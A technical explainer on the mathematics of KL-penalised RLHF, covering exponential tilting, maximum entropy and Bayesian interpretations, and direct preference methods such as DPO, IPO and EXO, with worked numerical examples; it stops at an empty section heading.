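The value of a prefix is the reference-weighted average of its values after one more token, which is a linear equation.

V depends on more than the average reward. Suppose that, under the reference model, the first token X leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, while the first token Y always leads to a reward of 1. The average reward is 1 in both cases, but at β = 1, V is 4.19 for X and 2.72 for Y, so the target raises the odds of X over Y by a factor of 1.54. X is the better start because the target then gives more weight to the completions with reward 2.

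Korbak lists several differences between KL-penalised training of language models and most maximum entropy reinforcement learning algorithms. Those algorithms usually define a target for each action in a given state, start from a uniform prior, and recompute the target as their estimates of future reward improve. In KL-penalised training, the target is a distribution over whole responses, with a pretrained model as the prior, and it doesn't change during training.

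### Fixing several averages at once

The maximum entropy form is useful when a developer cares about the share of outputs that have some property. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, call their method generation with distributional control. The developer chooses features φ₁, …, φ_k of a text and the average that each should have. For instance, φ₁ might be 1 for texts about sport, with a required average of 1, and φ₂ might be 1 for texts that mention a woman, with a required average of 0.5. Among the distributions that meet every requirement, the method aims for the one with the lowest KL divergence from the original model:

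$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(y)\Big)$$

Each requirement has its own natural parameter, and the proof is the same as above, with a sum of scores in place of λr. Requiring every text to have some property takes an infinite λ. In that limit, the exponential removes the texts without the property and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

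To find the λ's, Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from the original model, weight each text by exp(Σλᵢφᵢ), and adjust the λ's until the weighted averages of the features match the required ones. The toolkit *disco* (2023) documents the gradient for this adjustment, which is the current average minus the required one. The adjustment lowers λ for a feature that is too common and raises it for one that is too rare. The λ's have to be found together, because raising the share of scientists may also change the share of women.

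The main experiments use a version of GPT-2 that writes short Wikipedia-style biographies. Only 7.4% of its biographies were about women, and Khalifa and colleagues required 50%. For a single yes-or-no feature like this, the earlier formula for binary rewards gives λ = log(0.926/0.074) ≈ 2.53, and the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of 0.65 nats from the original model. After training, about 36% of the model's biographies were about women. The procedure stopped adjusting λ once the squared error fell below 0.01, which allows a target share as low as 40%. An imprecise target could therefore account for most of the gap, but at least some of it must come from fitting a network to the target.

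In a second experiment, they set four requirements at once. Science had to rise from 1.5% to 40% of biographies and art from about 10% to 40%, while business had to fall from 10.9% to 10% and sport from 19.5% to 10%. The trained model reached about 20% for science, 31.6% for art, 10.2% for business and 11.9% for sport. In further runs, they required every biography to be about one profession and half of them to be about women. The share about women ended between 28.8% and 37.7%, so their remark that the method raises each feature by "just the right amount" overstates the results.

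With a KL penalty, rewarding individual outputs can enforce a requirement on the whole distribution. At β = 1, for example, a reward of 2.53 for every biography of a woman gives exactly the 50% target. Khalifa and colleagues also write that methods which reward individual outputs cannot enforce such requirements, but this is right only for plain reward maximisation. The maximum entropy form adds a way to find the 2.53 from the 50% requirement. In RLHF, developers usually choose β and accept whatever average reward results.

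### What the principle can justify

Jaynes presented the maximum entropy principle as a way to infer probabilities from a known average without assuming more than is known. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson gave the principle an axiomatic basis. They considered rules for revising a prior distribution after learning the averages of some quantities, and required such a rule to be consistent. It should give a single answer, and that answer shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates or on whether we treat independent systems, or separate subsets of outcomes, together or apart. They concluded that the rule has to amount to minimising the KL divergence from the prior.

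When a developer trains a language model, the average reward of 1.350 follows from a choice of β. Nobody has learned it as a fact about good responses, so it isn't the kind of knowledge the axioms are about. We could still adopt the axioms as design requirements. For example, the subset axiom implies that a demand for more biographies of women should not change the mix of professions among them, and a developer may well want that.

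Even then, someone has to decide which average to fix. Suppose that in the three-response example we require C to have probability 0.529, as it does under the tilt, but don't fix the mean reward. The closest distribution to the reference model then keeps A and B in their original ratio of 5 to 3, at 0.294 and 0.177, whereas the tilt gives them 0.179 and 0.292. The two distributions differ because fixing the mean reward also takes B's reward into account.

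Another defence of maximum entropy doesn't depend on how we came by the average. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe a game that Flemming Topsøe first analysed in these terms in 1979. A forecaster assigns probabilities q to the possible outcomes and loses −log q(y) when y occurs. An opponent called Nature chooses the true distribution from those with the required average. The forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss is the maximum entropy distribution.

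The proof is short when the constraint fixes the average score. Log-probabilities in an exponential family are linear in the score, so forecasting the maximum entropy distribution gives the same expected loss whichever distribution Nature chooses within the constraint. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if Nature chooses the maximum entropy distribution, so its worst case is also higher.

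As a forecast, the tilt at λ = 1 gains an average of 0.323 nats over the reference model whenever the true distribution has mean reward 1.350. The forecast (0.25, 0.15, 0.60) has the same mean reward, but its average gain depends on which of these distributions is true. It gains 0.516 nats if the truth is (0.325, 0, 0.675) and loses 0.066 nats if the truth is (0, 0.65, 0.35).

This is a good reason to use the tilt as a forecast of text about which we know only the mean reward. It is a weaker reason to generate text from the tilt, because chatbot users don't suffer a logarithmic loss. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether one should maximise entropy. They point out that minimax rules have problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. For a developer, the principle amounts to a preference for raising the average reward with as little change as possible. The tilt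 follows if KL divergence is the right measure of change, but the principle doesn't show that it is.

### The reward as evidence

Bayes' rule also starts from a base distribution. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, and renormalises. The tilt has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues argue that we should read it this way, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence provided by the reward, and the target as the posterior.

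A likelihood is a probability, so it can't exceed one. In his thesis, Korbak therefore assumes that rewards are never positive, and introduces a yes-or-no variable O with

$$p(O = 1 \mid y) = e^{r(y)}$$

Here β is 1, or we have already divided the reward by β. If the reward has a maximum, we can subtract it so that every reward is at most 0, which doesn't change the target. In the three-response example, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0. Suppose a judge approves A with probability 0.135, B with probability 0.368, and C always. If we sample responses from the reference model and keep only those the judge approves, they follow the target exactly. The judge approves about 38% of the samples.

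In these terms, Z is the overall probability of approval. By the earlier identity for J, J/β is a lower bound on log Z, and the two are equal only when the policy is the posterior. Statisticians often can't compute a posterior, so they choose the distribution from some manageable class that maximises a bound of this kind. This is called variational inference, and KL-penalised reinforcement learning is an instance of it. The general approach of treating decisions this way is called control as inference.

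*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's trajectories, the sequences of states it passes through. The algebra still holds, but an agent controls only its own actions. Conditioning whole trajectories on success also makes lucky events that no policy can bring about more likely, such as a search engine returning the right page on the first attempt. When the environment is random, even an ideal policy may therefore be unable to match the posterior over trajectories.

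### When the update is literally Bayesian

For a strict rule, the Bayesian reading is correct. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Let b(y) be 1 if a response has no curse words and 0 otherwise (their printed definition swaps the two values). The distribution π_ref(y)b(y)/Z is then the reference model conditioned on not cursing. Maximum entropy and Bayes' rule agree in this case, because the same distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the reference model among all distributions that give no probability to responses with curse words.

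With a reward of 1 or 0 and a finite β, the tilt is milder than conditioning on success. It changes the total probabilities of success and failure but keeps the relative probabilities within each group the same. Philosophers call this Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for evidence that makes an event more probable without making it certain.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, discuss which rewards correspond to which conditions. In their simple example, a model predicts camera images and gets a reward of 1 if there is a cat in the frame. They describe maximising this reward as equivalent to conditioning on a cat being there. This is true only with the KL penalty, in the limit of small β. Without the penalty, a model that always shows the same cat also gets the maximum reward.

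Their harder case is a reward for images that people find beautiful. A model could get a high reward by predicting a more beautiful world, or by predicting images made to please the particular rater. To make the condition clearer, they suggest estimating the probability that a response has a definite property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, exp(r) is then that probability, and the tilt is an ordinary Bayesian update on the response having the property.

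The update follows Bayes' rule for a single judgement only when β = 1. Suppose one response has the property with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. At β = 1, the update multiplies the odds of the first response against the second by 1.5. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, as if ten independent judges had each confirmed the property.

Most reward models don't estimate the logarithm of such a probability, so exp(r/β) is a weight that the developer has chosen. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, therefore calls this weight a pseudo-likelihood and describes the tilt as a generalised Bayes update. In generalised Bayesian inference, statisticians replace the likelihood with exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is a loss and η is a learning rate that they have to set. This description of the target is accurate, but a generalised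 update lacks the main attraction of Bayes' rule, which is that the evidence determines the strength of the update.

### Arguments for and against the Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues mainly argue that the Bayesian reading explains the KL penalty. On their account, the goal is a posterior, and the KL term is there because every posterior has a prior, whereas the usual account treats the term as a patch against degenerate text when maximising reward. They also point out that reinforcement learning without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while methods such as distributional control, which minimise a divergence from a target without maximising a reward, work well. They conclude that the minimised divergence accounts for the success of RLHF. These comparisons show that one can do without reinforcement learning, but not that one can do without a reward, since the features and λ's in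 distributional control serve the same purpose.

The Bayesian reading also connects two methods of alignment. Discarding bad responses and drawing again, without changing the model, samples from a posterior, while fine-tuning trains a network to approximate one. Both may have the same target, so it is possible in principle to try out a target by sampling before training a model on it.

In his thesis, Korbak extends this to the whole life of a model, with the posterior from one stage of training as the prior for the next. The algebra supports him as long as each stage reaches its target. If a stage with reward r₁ and coefficient β₁ precedes one with r₂ and β₂, and the second takes the result of the first as its reference, the final distribution is proportional to

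$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1(y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

and the order makes no difference. The formula also contains a warning. Repeating a stage with the same reward and an updated reference counts the same evidence again, so three rounds at β = 0.3 have the same target as one round at β = 0.1.

The value of the tilt depends on whether a model should stay close to the prior. Korbak argues that it should, because we can never be certain that the reward is right, and human text carries much information about what people want and how they reason. Staying close to the prior may also keep the model's behaviour understandable.

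The opposing view is that someone who wants the best answer has no use for a random draw from a posterior. If variety matters, on this view, the reward should include it. Someone who wants ten different ideas could reward sets of ten for being different, and closeness to web text is an odd substitute for that. The penalty would then be a practical way to keep the model exploring and its responses in the region where the reward model is reliable. The formula for π* is consistent with both views, which differ over what a language model is for. The prior is part of the goal if the model is meant to predict or represent what people write, but it is only a practical aid if the model is a decision-maker that happened to learn from text.

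Korbak and colleagues concede two weaknesses. The reading offers little guidance on settings such as β, and it doesn't yet explain a pattern that Bai and colleagues had reported in 2022, in which the mean reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The exponential family goes some way towards explaining this pattern. Suppose that the variance of the reward, σ², stays the same as λ grows, which is exactly true if rewards have a normal distribution under the reference model. The derivatives of log Z then give a rise in mean reward of λσ² and a divergence of λ²σ²/2, so that

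$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

In the three-response example, the formula predicts a rise of 0.63 at λ = 1, close to the actual 0.65, even though the variance isn't constant. But the result applies to a series of targets, and the intermediate models produced while training toward a single target don't necessarily follow the same curve.

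It is also uncertain whether training produces anything like the posterior. Hubinger and colleagues call the claim that it does the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. They consider it important for safety because they want to know whether the trained model is still predicting text under some condition or has become an agent. They note that fine-tuned models often settle on one successful kind of answer and ignore others that are equally good, which a model that had reached the target would not do. Developers also often limit the divergence by stopping training early instead of using an explicit penalty, and Hubinger and colleagues don't believe the formal result covers this. They think the difference may be small in practice, citing an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty brought no more true reward than early stopping at the same divergence. With or without an explicit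 penalty, the mathematics can't settle the hypothesis, because it concerns only the probabilities of responses to the training prompts. Two networks that assign identical probabilities to those responses could compute them in different ways and behave differently on other prompts.

### Example answers and examples in the prompt

Fan extends the Bayesian account to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers, and to in-context learning, in which it learns a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed.

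The argument about in-context learning starts from a model of how the examples arise. Nature draws a task f from some prior over tasks, and then f produces the examples D and the answer to a new question x. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss averages over the tasks that remain plausible:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid D)}\big[f(y\mid x)\big]$$

A flexible enough network trained with log loss on many such tasks should approximate this distribution. Supervised fine-tuning also minimises log loss, so it finds the model with the lowest forward KL divergence from the distribution that produced its example answers.

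To bring in rewards, Fan applies the same procedure to the target π*. Minimising KL(π*‖π) means maximising

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

A developer can approximate the tilted distribution by sampling responses from the reference model, weighting each by e<sup>r/β</sup>, and fine-tuning on them as example answers.

This is correct, but Fan then treats PPO training as an approximation to the same forward-KL problem, whereas KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π*). The two problems have the same solution if the network can represent π* exactly, but generally different ones if it can't. Fan's experiments, on Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, don't resolve this difficulty. In one of them, a PPO-style update and GRPO, a method that judges each response against others to the same prompt, changed the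 model in nearly the same way while sampling stayed anchored to the reference model, but not without the anchor. Both are reinforcement-learning methods of the same type, so their agreement is little evidence about whether supervised fine-tuning would produce the same result.

In this account, the posterior for in-context learning describes uncertainty about which task the examples come from, and each example has a real likelihood under each task. The RLHF target is instead a distribution over responses, weighted by a reward and a β that someone chose.

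DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, often performed worse when users put worked examples in the prompt. Fan uses the framework to interpret this finding. On Fan's account, training had fitted the model to the target for prompts without examples, and nothing had taught it to combine that target with what the examples imply. A mismatch between the prompts used in training and those used later would also cause this drop, so the finding isn't evidence for the Bayesian account over simpler ones.

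## How do direct preference methods use the tilt without a reward model?

The formula for the target turns a reward into a policy. It can also be inverted to give the reward for which a given policy is the exact target. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this inverse to train a language model on preference pairs in one stage, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

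### Deriving the loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the expensive one. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

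The probability of a choice now depends only on the target and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues put the network's policy π in place of the unknown π* and look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. If we write h for the log-ratio gap of a pair,

$$h(y_w,y_l) = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

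then the DPO loss is the average of −log σ(βh) over the preference pairs. This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) in place of r. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair, and the model never has to generate text during training.

In the three-response example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the target's implicit rewards are the original rewards minus log Z, which gives −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. The difference between C and B is still 1, so the predicted probability that C is preferred to B is still σ(1) = 0.731.

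The log-ratio form does not limit which rewards DPO can express. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward gives a log-ratio, and it changes neither the predicted choices nor the target. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each set of rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt contains exactly one reward of this form, the one with Z(x) = 1.

### What the loss changes in the model

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

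$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−βh) scales the step and is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference model, and falls to about 0.05 once the preferred response leads by 3 units of implicit reward. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

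The loss compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference model, so even an exact solution can make the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. At β = 5, for example, people prefer B to A 73% of the time, but the tilt raises the odds of B against A only from 0.6 to 0.73, so B remains less likely than A. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore measure how often training moves the odds of a pair in the preferred direction. They show that this accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss.

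Both responses in a pair can also lose probability. This happens to A and B at the exact target for β = 1, because C gains what they lose. Whether a drop in the probability of preferred responses during DPO is a fault therefore depends on which responses gain, and the loss for the pair A and B contains no information about that.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

People make two claims about DPO that need separate conditions. One is that DPO leads to the same policy as fitting a reward model to the same pairs and then maximising the KL-penalised objective. The other is that this policy is the tilt by the reward behind people's choices. Both are true if

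- people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward;
- the network can represent the tilt by that reward;
- the pairs cover the responses, so that chains of comparisons connect every response the reference model can give;
- there is an unlimited amount of data.

Minimising the loss then makes every predicted preference equal the true one. The implicit reward equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, and the policy equals π*.

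Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) come close to these conditions in a toy experiment in *FestDPO*. FestDPO is a version of DPO for fast image and protein generators, and it estimates the probabilities in the loss from samples. They labelled pairs of one-dimensional data using a known reward and the Bradley–Terry model, then trained four small generators on them. All four ended with a KL divergence of about 0.003 from the tilted target.

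DPO and RLHF can have the same optimal policy even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this holds for any human preferences, provided that some finite reward minimises the reward model's loss. Both methods minimise the same function, written in terms of rewards for RLHF and policies for DPO. The same argument applies to a finite dataset. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong or there is little data, both methods fit the same inaccurate reward.

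### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

For any three responses, the reward differences sum to zero, since (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the corresponding log-odds of people's choices must also sum to zero. Cyclic preferences break this rule, and preferences with a consistent order can break it too.

Suppose people prefer B to A, C to B and C to A, each 73.1% of the time. The log-odds are 1 for all three pairs, but under the Bradley–Terry model, if B leads A by 1 and C leads B by 1, then C leads A by 2 and should win 88.1% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit sets both gaps to about 0.685. It wrongly predicts 66.5% for B over A and for C over B, and 79.7% for C over A. If nobody compares C with A, both fitted gaps are 1. So when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the target distribution depends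 on which pairs the developer chose to show people.

Wills and colleagues measure the failure by the sum of the log-odds around a triangle, squared and averaged over random triples of responses, which they call the triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when some reward reproduces the preferences. They bound the excess loss of the best available model by

$$\tfrac18\,(\text{error in approximating the best-fitting score}) + \tfrac1{24}\,(\text{triangle-curl})$$

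A larger network reduces only the first term. In the example, the lowest excess loss any network can reach is about 0.011 nats per comparison. That is small even though the prediction errors are quite visible, so a developer who watches only the loss could easily miss them.

### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is right, but people compare only B and C. Minimising the DPO loss then fixes the odds of C against B at 1.81 but leaves the probability of A free. The target (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) minimises the loss, and so does the policy (0.990, 0.0036, 0.0064), which gives A, the worst response, 99% of the time. The KL-penalised objective J is 1.027 for the target and −0.62 for the other policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example with infinitely many optimal policies.

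A reward model trained on these pairs also has no data on A, so it extrapolates A's reward from A's similarity to B and C. The penalised objective then determines A's probability from that reward. If the reward is too high by 1, the odds of A under the target are too high by a factor of e<sup>1/β</sup>. DPO has no step that sets A's probability in this way. Its loss doesn't measure the KL divergence from the reference model, and A's probability depends on the side effects of updates for B and C.

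Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that generalises this. Offline methods such as DPO need data that cover every policy, while online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best one. Raheja and Pochhi define full coverage to mean that, for every policy π, the average of π(y)/μ(y) over the policy's own responses stays below a constant C, where μ is the distribution from which the compared responses are drawn. For a policy that always gives the same response y, this average is 1/μ(y), so 1/μ(y) must be below C for every y. C must therefore be at least the number of possible responses, which is enormous even for short texts. So for free text, DPO always depends on how the network generalises.

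In their proof sketch, they attribute the advantage of online methods to exploring responses missing from the data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model scores the new responses and people add no new judgements. A better explanation is that online training measures the penalty on responses the policy produces, so any large drift from the reference model raises the penalty. Hybrid preference optimisation, one remedy in their survey, fits this explanation because it keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples.

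### Responses that always win

With finite data, one response in a pair often wins every recorded comparison. The loss −log σ(βh) for that pair then keeps falling as h grows, so the best policy gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who pointed this out, say the KL regularisation weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

This can happen even when the true preference isn't deterministic. If people prefer one response 80% of the time and we ask three of them, all three agree with probability 0.52. If we ask only one person, as in many datasets, one response always has all the wins. A finite optimum exists only if, however we divide the responses to a prompt into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other, so a single comparison is never enough.

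Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the effect with three possible responses and a policy consisting of three adjustable scores. The dataset had three comparisons, in which *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *a* beat *c*. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on *a* for every β they tried. They also report that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. This is right if the response has lost at least once, but in the dataset they print for this case, the third response appears in no comparison, so the loss would not constrain its probability.

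β still matters if training stops early. A predicted preference of 99% needs a log-ratio gap of 4.6/β, which is 4.6 at β = 1 and 46 at β = 0.1. A real network also shares its parameters among thousands of prompts, so it can't fit every pair separately.

Two-stage training has the same problem in principle, since the best-fitting reward difference is infinite when a response has never lost a comparison. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model and it underfits. This keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty works as intended. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

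The sentiment experiment in the original DPO paper had deterministic labels too. Rafailov and colleagues used a classifier to label pairs of film-review continuations, and the more positive continuation always won, so with unlimited training DPO would not have converged to the tilt by the classifier's score. Across 22 runs with various methods and settings, evaluated every 100 steps, DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with PPO using the classifier itself as the reward. No policy can beat the tilts by the true reward at a given divergence, so PPO must have stopped well short of its own target. This is good evidence that DPO was the better optimiser in this setting, but it doesn't show that DPO reached the tilt.

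### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the logarithm of the odds. They consider a family of objectives in which a function Ψ transforms the probability of winning:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(P(y\succ y'))\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ΨPO objective is the usual penalised objective with the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) over opponents y′ as the reward, so its target is always an exponential tilt. If Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) = r(y) − r(y′). The average over opponents is then r(y) minus a constant, so the target is the same as in RLHF and DPO.

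This choice of Ψ has no upper bound. Raising a response's probability of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) leaves the probability as it is, with Ψ(p) = p. The reward is then w(y), the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ, and the target is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$$

Since w lies between 0 and 1, the tilt can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e<sup>1/β</sup>, even if one of them always wins.

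To train towards this target without first estimating w, we can use the fact that the target's log-ratio gap between y and y′ is (w(y) − w(y′))/β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace w(y) − w(y′) by the recorded outcome, 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. The average outcome for a given pair is P(y ≻ y′) and not w(y) − w(y′), so the replacement looks wrong. But the gap is a term for y minus the same term for y′, and averaging each term's outcomes over the opponents brings w back. The two squared-error losses then differ only by a constant. Each comparison enters twice, once in each order, and adding the two squared errors gives, up to a constant factor and an additive constant,

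$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

IPO thus moves the gap towards a fixed value, while DPO increases it without limit. If a prompt has only two possible responses and people compare them many times, the fitted gaps are as follows.

| Share of wins | β × gap under DPO | β × gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
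| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.499 |
| 100% | no finite value | 0.50 |

In the three-response example, A, B and C win 35%, 57% and 76% of the time against opponents drawn from the reference model. At β = 1 the IPO target is 0.427, 0.317 and 0.256, much closer to the reference model than the DPO target is. At β = 0.2 the IPO target is 0.173, 0.303 and 0.524, almost the same as the DPO target at β = 1. A value of β that suits one method therefore doesn't indicate which value suits the other.

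IPO doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, because w exists for any preferences, including cyclic ones. But its reward for a response depends on which other responses it is compared with. B's reward exceeds A's by 0.23 if both are compared only with A, and by 0.15 if both are compared only with C. A developer who collected the same kinds of judgements on stronger responses would therefore get a different target, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

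The evidence for IPO in this paper comes from problems with two to four responses. In the largest, the fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the first beats the second 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, DPO favours the first response and IPO the fourth. But if people compare all pairs equally often, DPO's exact optimum also favours the fourth, because Bradley–Terry scores then rank responses by their total share of wins, which is 75% for the fourth and about 50% for the first. The reported DPO result may come from an uneven sample or from incomplete training. The argument about undefeated responses does not depend on this result.

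### When the network cannot represent the target

With unlimited data, the excess DPO loss is the KL divergence from people's choice probabilities to the model's predictions, averaged over the recorded pairs. If the network can't match all of those probabilities, DPO fits them as closely as it can on the pairs in the dataset. KL-penalised reinforcement learning instead looks for the policy with the lowest KL(π‖π*), and the two methods can produce different policies.

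Suppose that, in the three-response example, the network can't tell B from C and has to keep them in their original ratio of 3 to 2. Its only choice is how much probability q to give to B and C together. With β = 1, the different criteria give these values:

| Criterion | Best q |
|---|---|
| Penalised reward, or KL(π‖π*) | 0.802 |
| KL(π*‖π) | 0.821 |
| DPO, responses drawn from the reference model | 0.791 |
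| DPO, only A compared with B | 0.731 |
| DPO, only A compared with C | 0.881 |

DPO's result depends on the choice of pairs, even though the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and data is plentiful. Training an accurate reward model and then using reinforcement learning gives 0.802 in every case, because the first stage learns the rewards without the policy's restriction. The two-stage method has this advantage as long as the reward model is less restricted than the policy.

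Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, describe the difference as one between the two directions of KL divergence. On their account, DPO corresponds to minimising the forward divergence KL(π*‖π), which favours a policy that covers all of the target and may put weight on responses between the target's peaks. The example shows that this correspondence is not exact for pairs. As in the forward direction, people's preferences are the first argument of DPO's divergence and the model's predictions are the second, but DPO compares choices within pairs rather than whole distributions.

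Ji and colleagues propose efficient exact optimisation (EXO). For each prompt, it draws K responses from the reference model and forms two softmax distributions over them, one from the policy's log-ratios and one from the rewards. The loss is the KL divergence from the policy's distribution to the reward's, which reverses the order in DPO. Ji and colleagues prove that, in the limit, EXO improves the policy in the same direction as reinforcement learning, whatever the network can represent. They also report better results than DPO and PPO on summarisation, dialogue and instruction following. In the form with a reward model, EXO needs a training stage that DPO skips, although it still avoids reinforcement learning.

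Later work treats the same weakness as an estimation problem. According to Wills and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee shows that a restricted policy class can keep DPO's implicit rewards from representing the true reward, even under the Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues prove that the approximation error vanishes as a network grows, but their bound on this error is weak for language. The bound shrinks as a power of network size (depth times width), with an exponent of at most 4/d, where d is the number of input dimensions. With d = 1,000, a network a million times larger reduces the bound by about 5%. Real networks presumably do much better, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

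### When is a log-ratio the right reward?

So far, the log-ratio has come from the KL penalty. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, ask when it is right for reasons that have to do with the data. They consider pairs in which the preferred response comes from the reference model and the rejected one from another distribution π_l. If we see two responses without knowing which is which, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that y₁ is the preferred one:

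$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_l(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_l(y_2)}$$

This has the Bradley–Terry form with log(π_ref/π_l) as the reward, although nobody has compared anything. DPO matches it with β log(π/π_ref), and its optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO moves the policy past the reference model, continuing in the direction from the rejected distribution to the reference. At β = 0.1, it raises the ratio of reference to rejected probabilities to the tenth power.

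Won and colleagues start from a desired target π* and derive which rejected responses DPO needs to reach it. They should come from π_l ∝ π_ref(π_ref/π*)<sup>β</sup>. If π* is the reference model tilted by r/β, then π_l is the reference model tilted by −r. In the three-response example, the rejected response should be A, B or C with probabilities 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042, respectively. Developers disagree about whether rejected responses should be clearly bad or only slightly worse than the chosen ones. Under this result, how bad they should be depends on the target.

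Under this condition, Won and colleagues prove that the log-ratio is the only reward, up to a constant, for which fitting the preferences recovers π*. If the preferences instead reflect the target's own probabilities, so that people choose y₁ over y₂ with log-odds β log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)), the right reward is β log π, with no reference model.

They defend the condition by showing that it is equivalent to an ordering in which the target separates preferred from rejected responses more than the reference model does, and the reference model separates them more than π_l does. But the equivalence, as they state it, concerns the two responses in a single pair. For one pair, some positive β always fits if both changes in separation go in the same direction. DPO uses the same β for all pairs, and the ordering doesn't guarantee that one value fits them all.

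In a synthetic test, they built the target and rejected distributions so that the condition held exactly. DPO came closer to the target than four other direct methods, as the theorem predicts. On real instruction-following data, they found that the log-ratio explanation fits better than the one without a reference model. That comparison favours DPO's reward over one alternative, but it doesn't show that real rejected responses follow the ideal distribution.

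### A common account of direct methods

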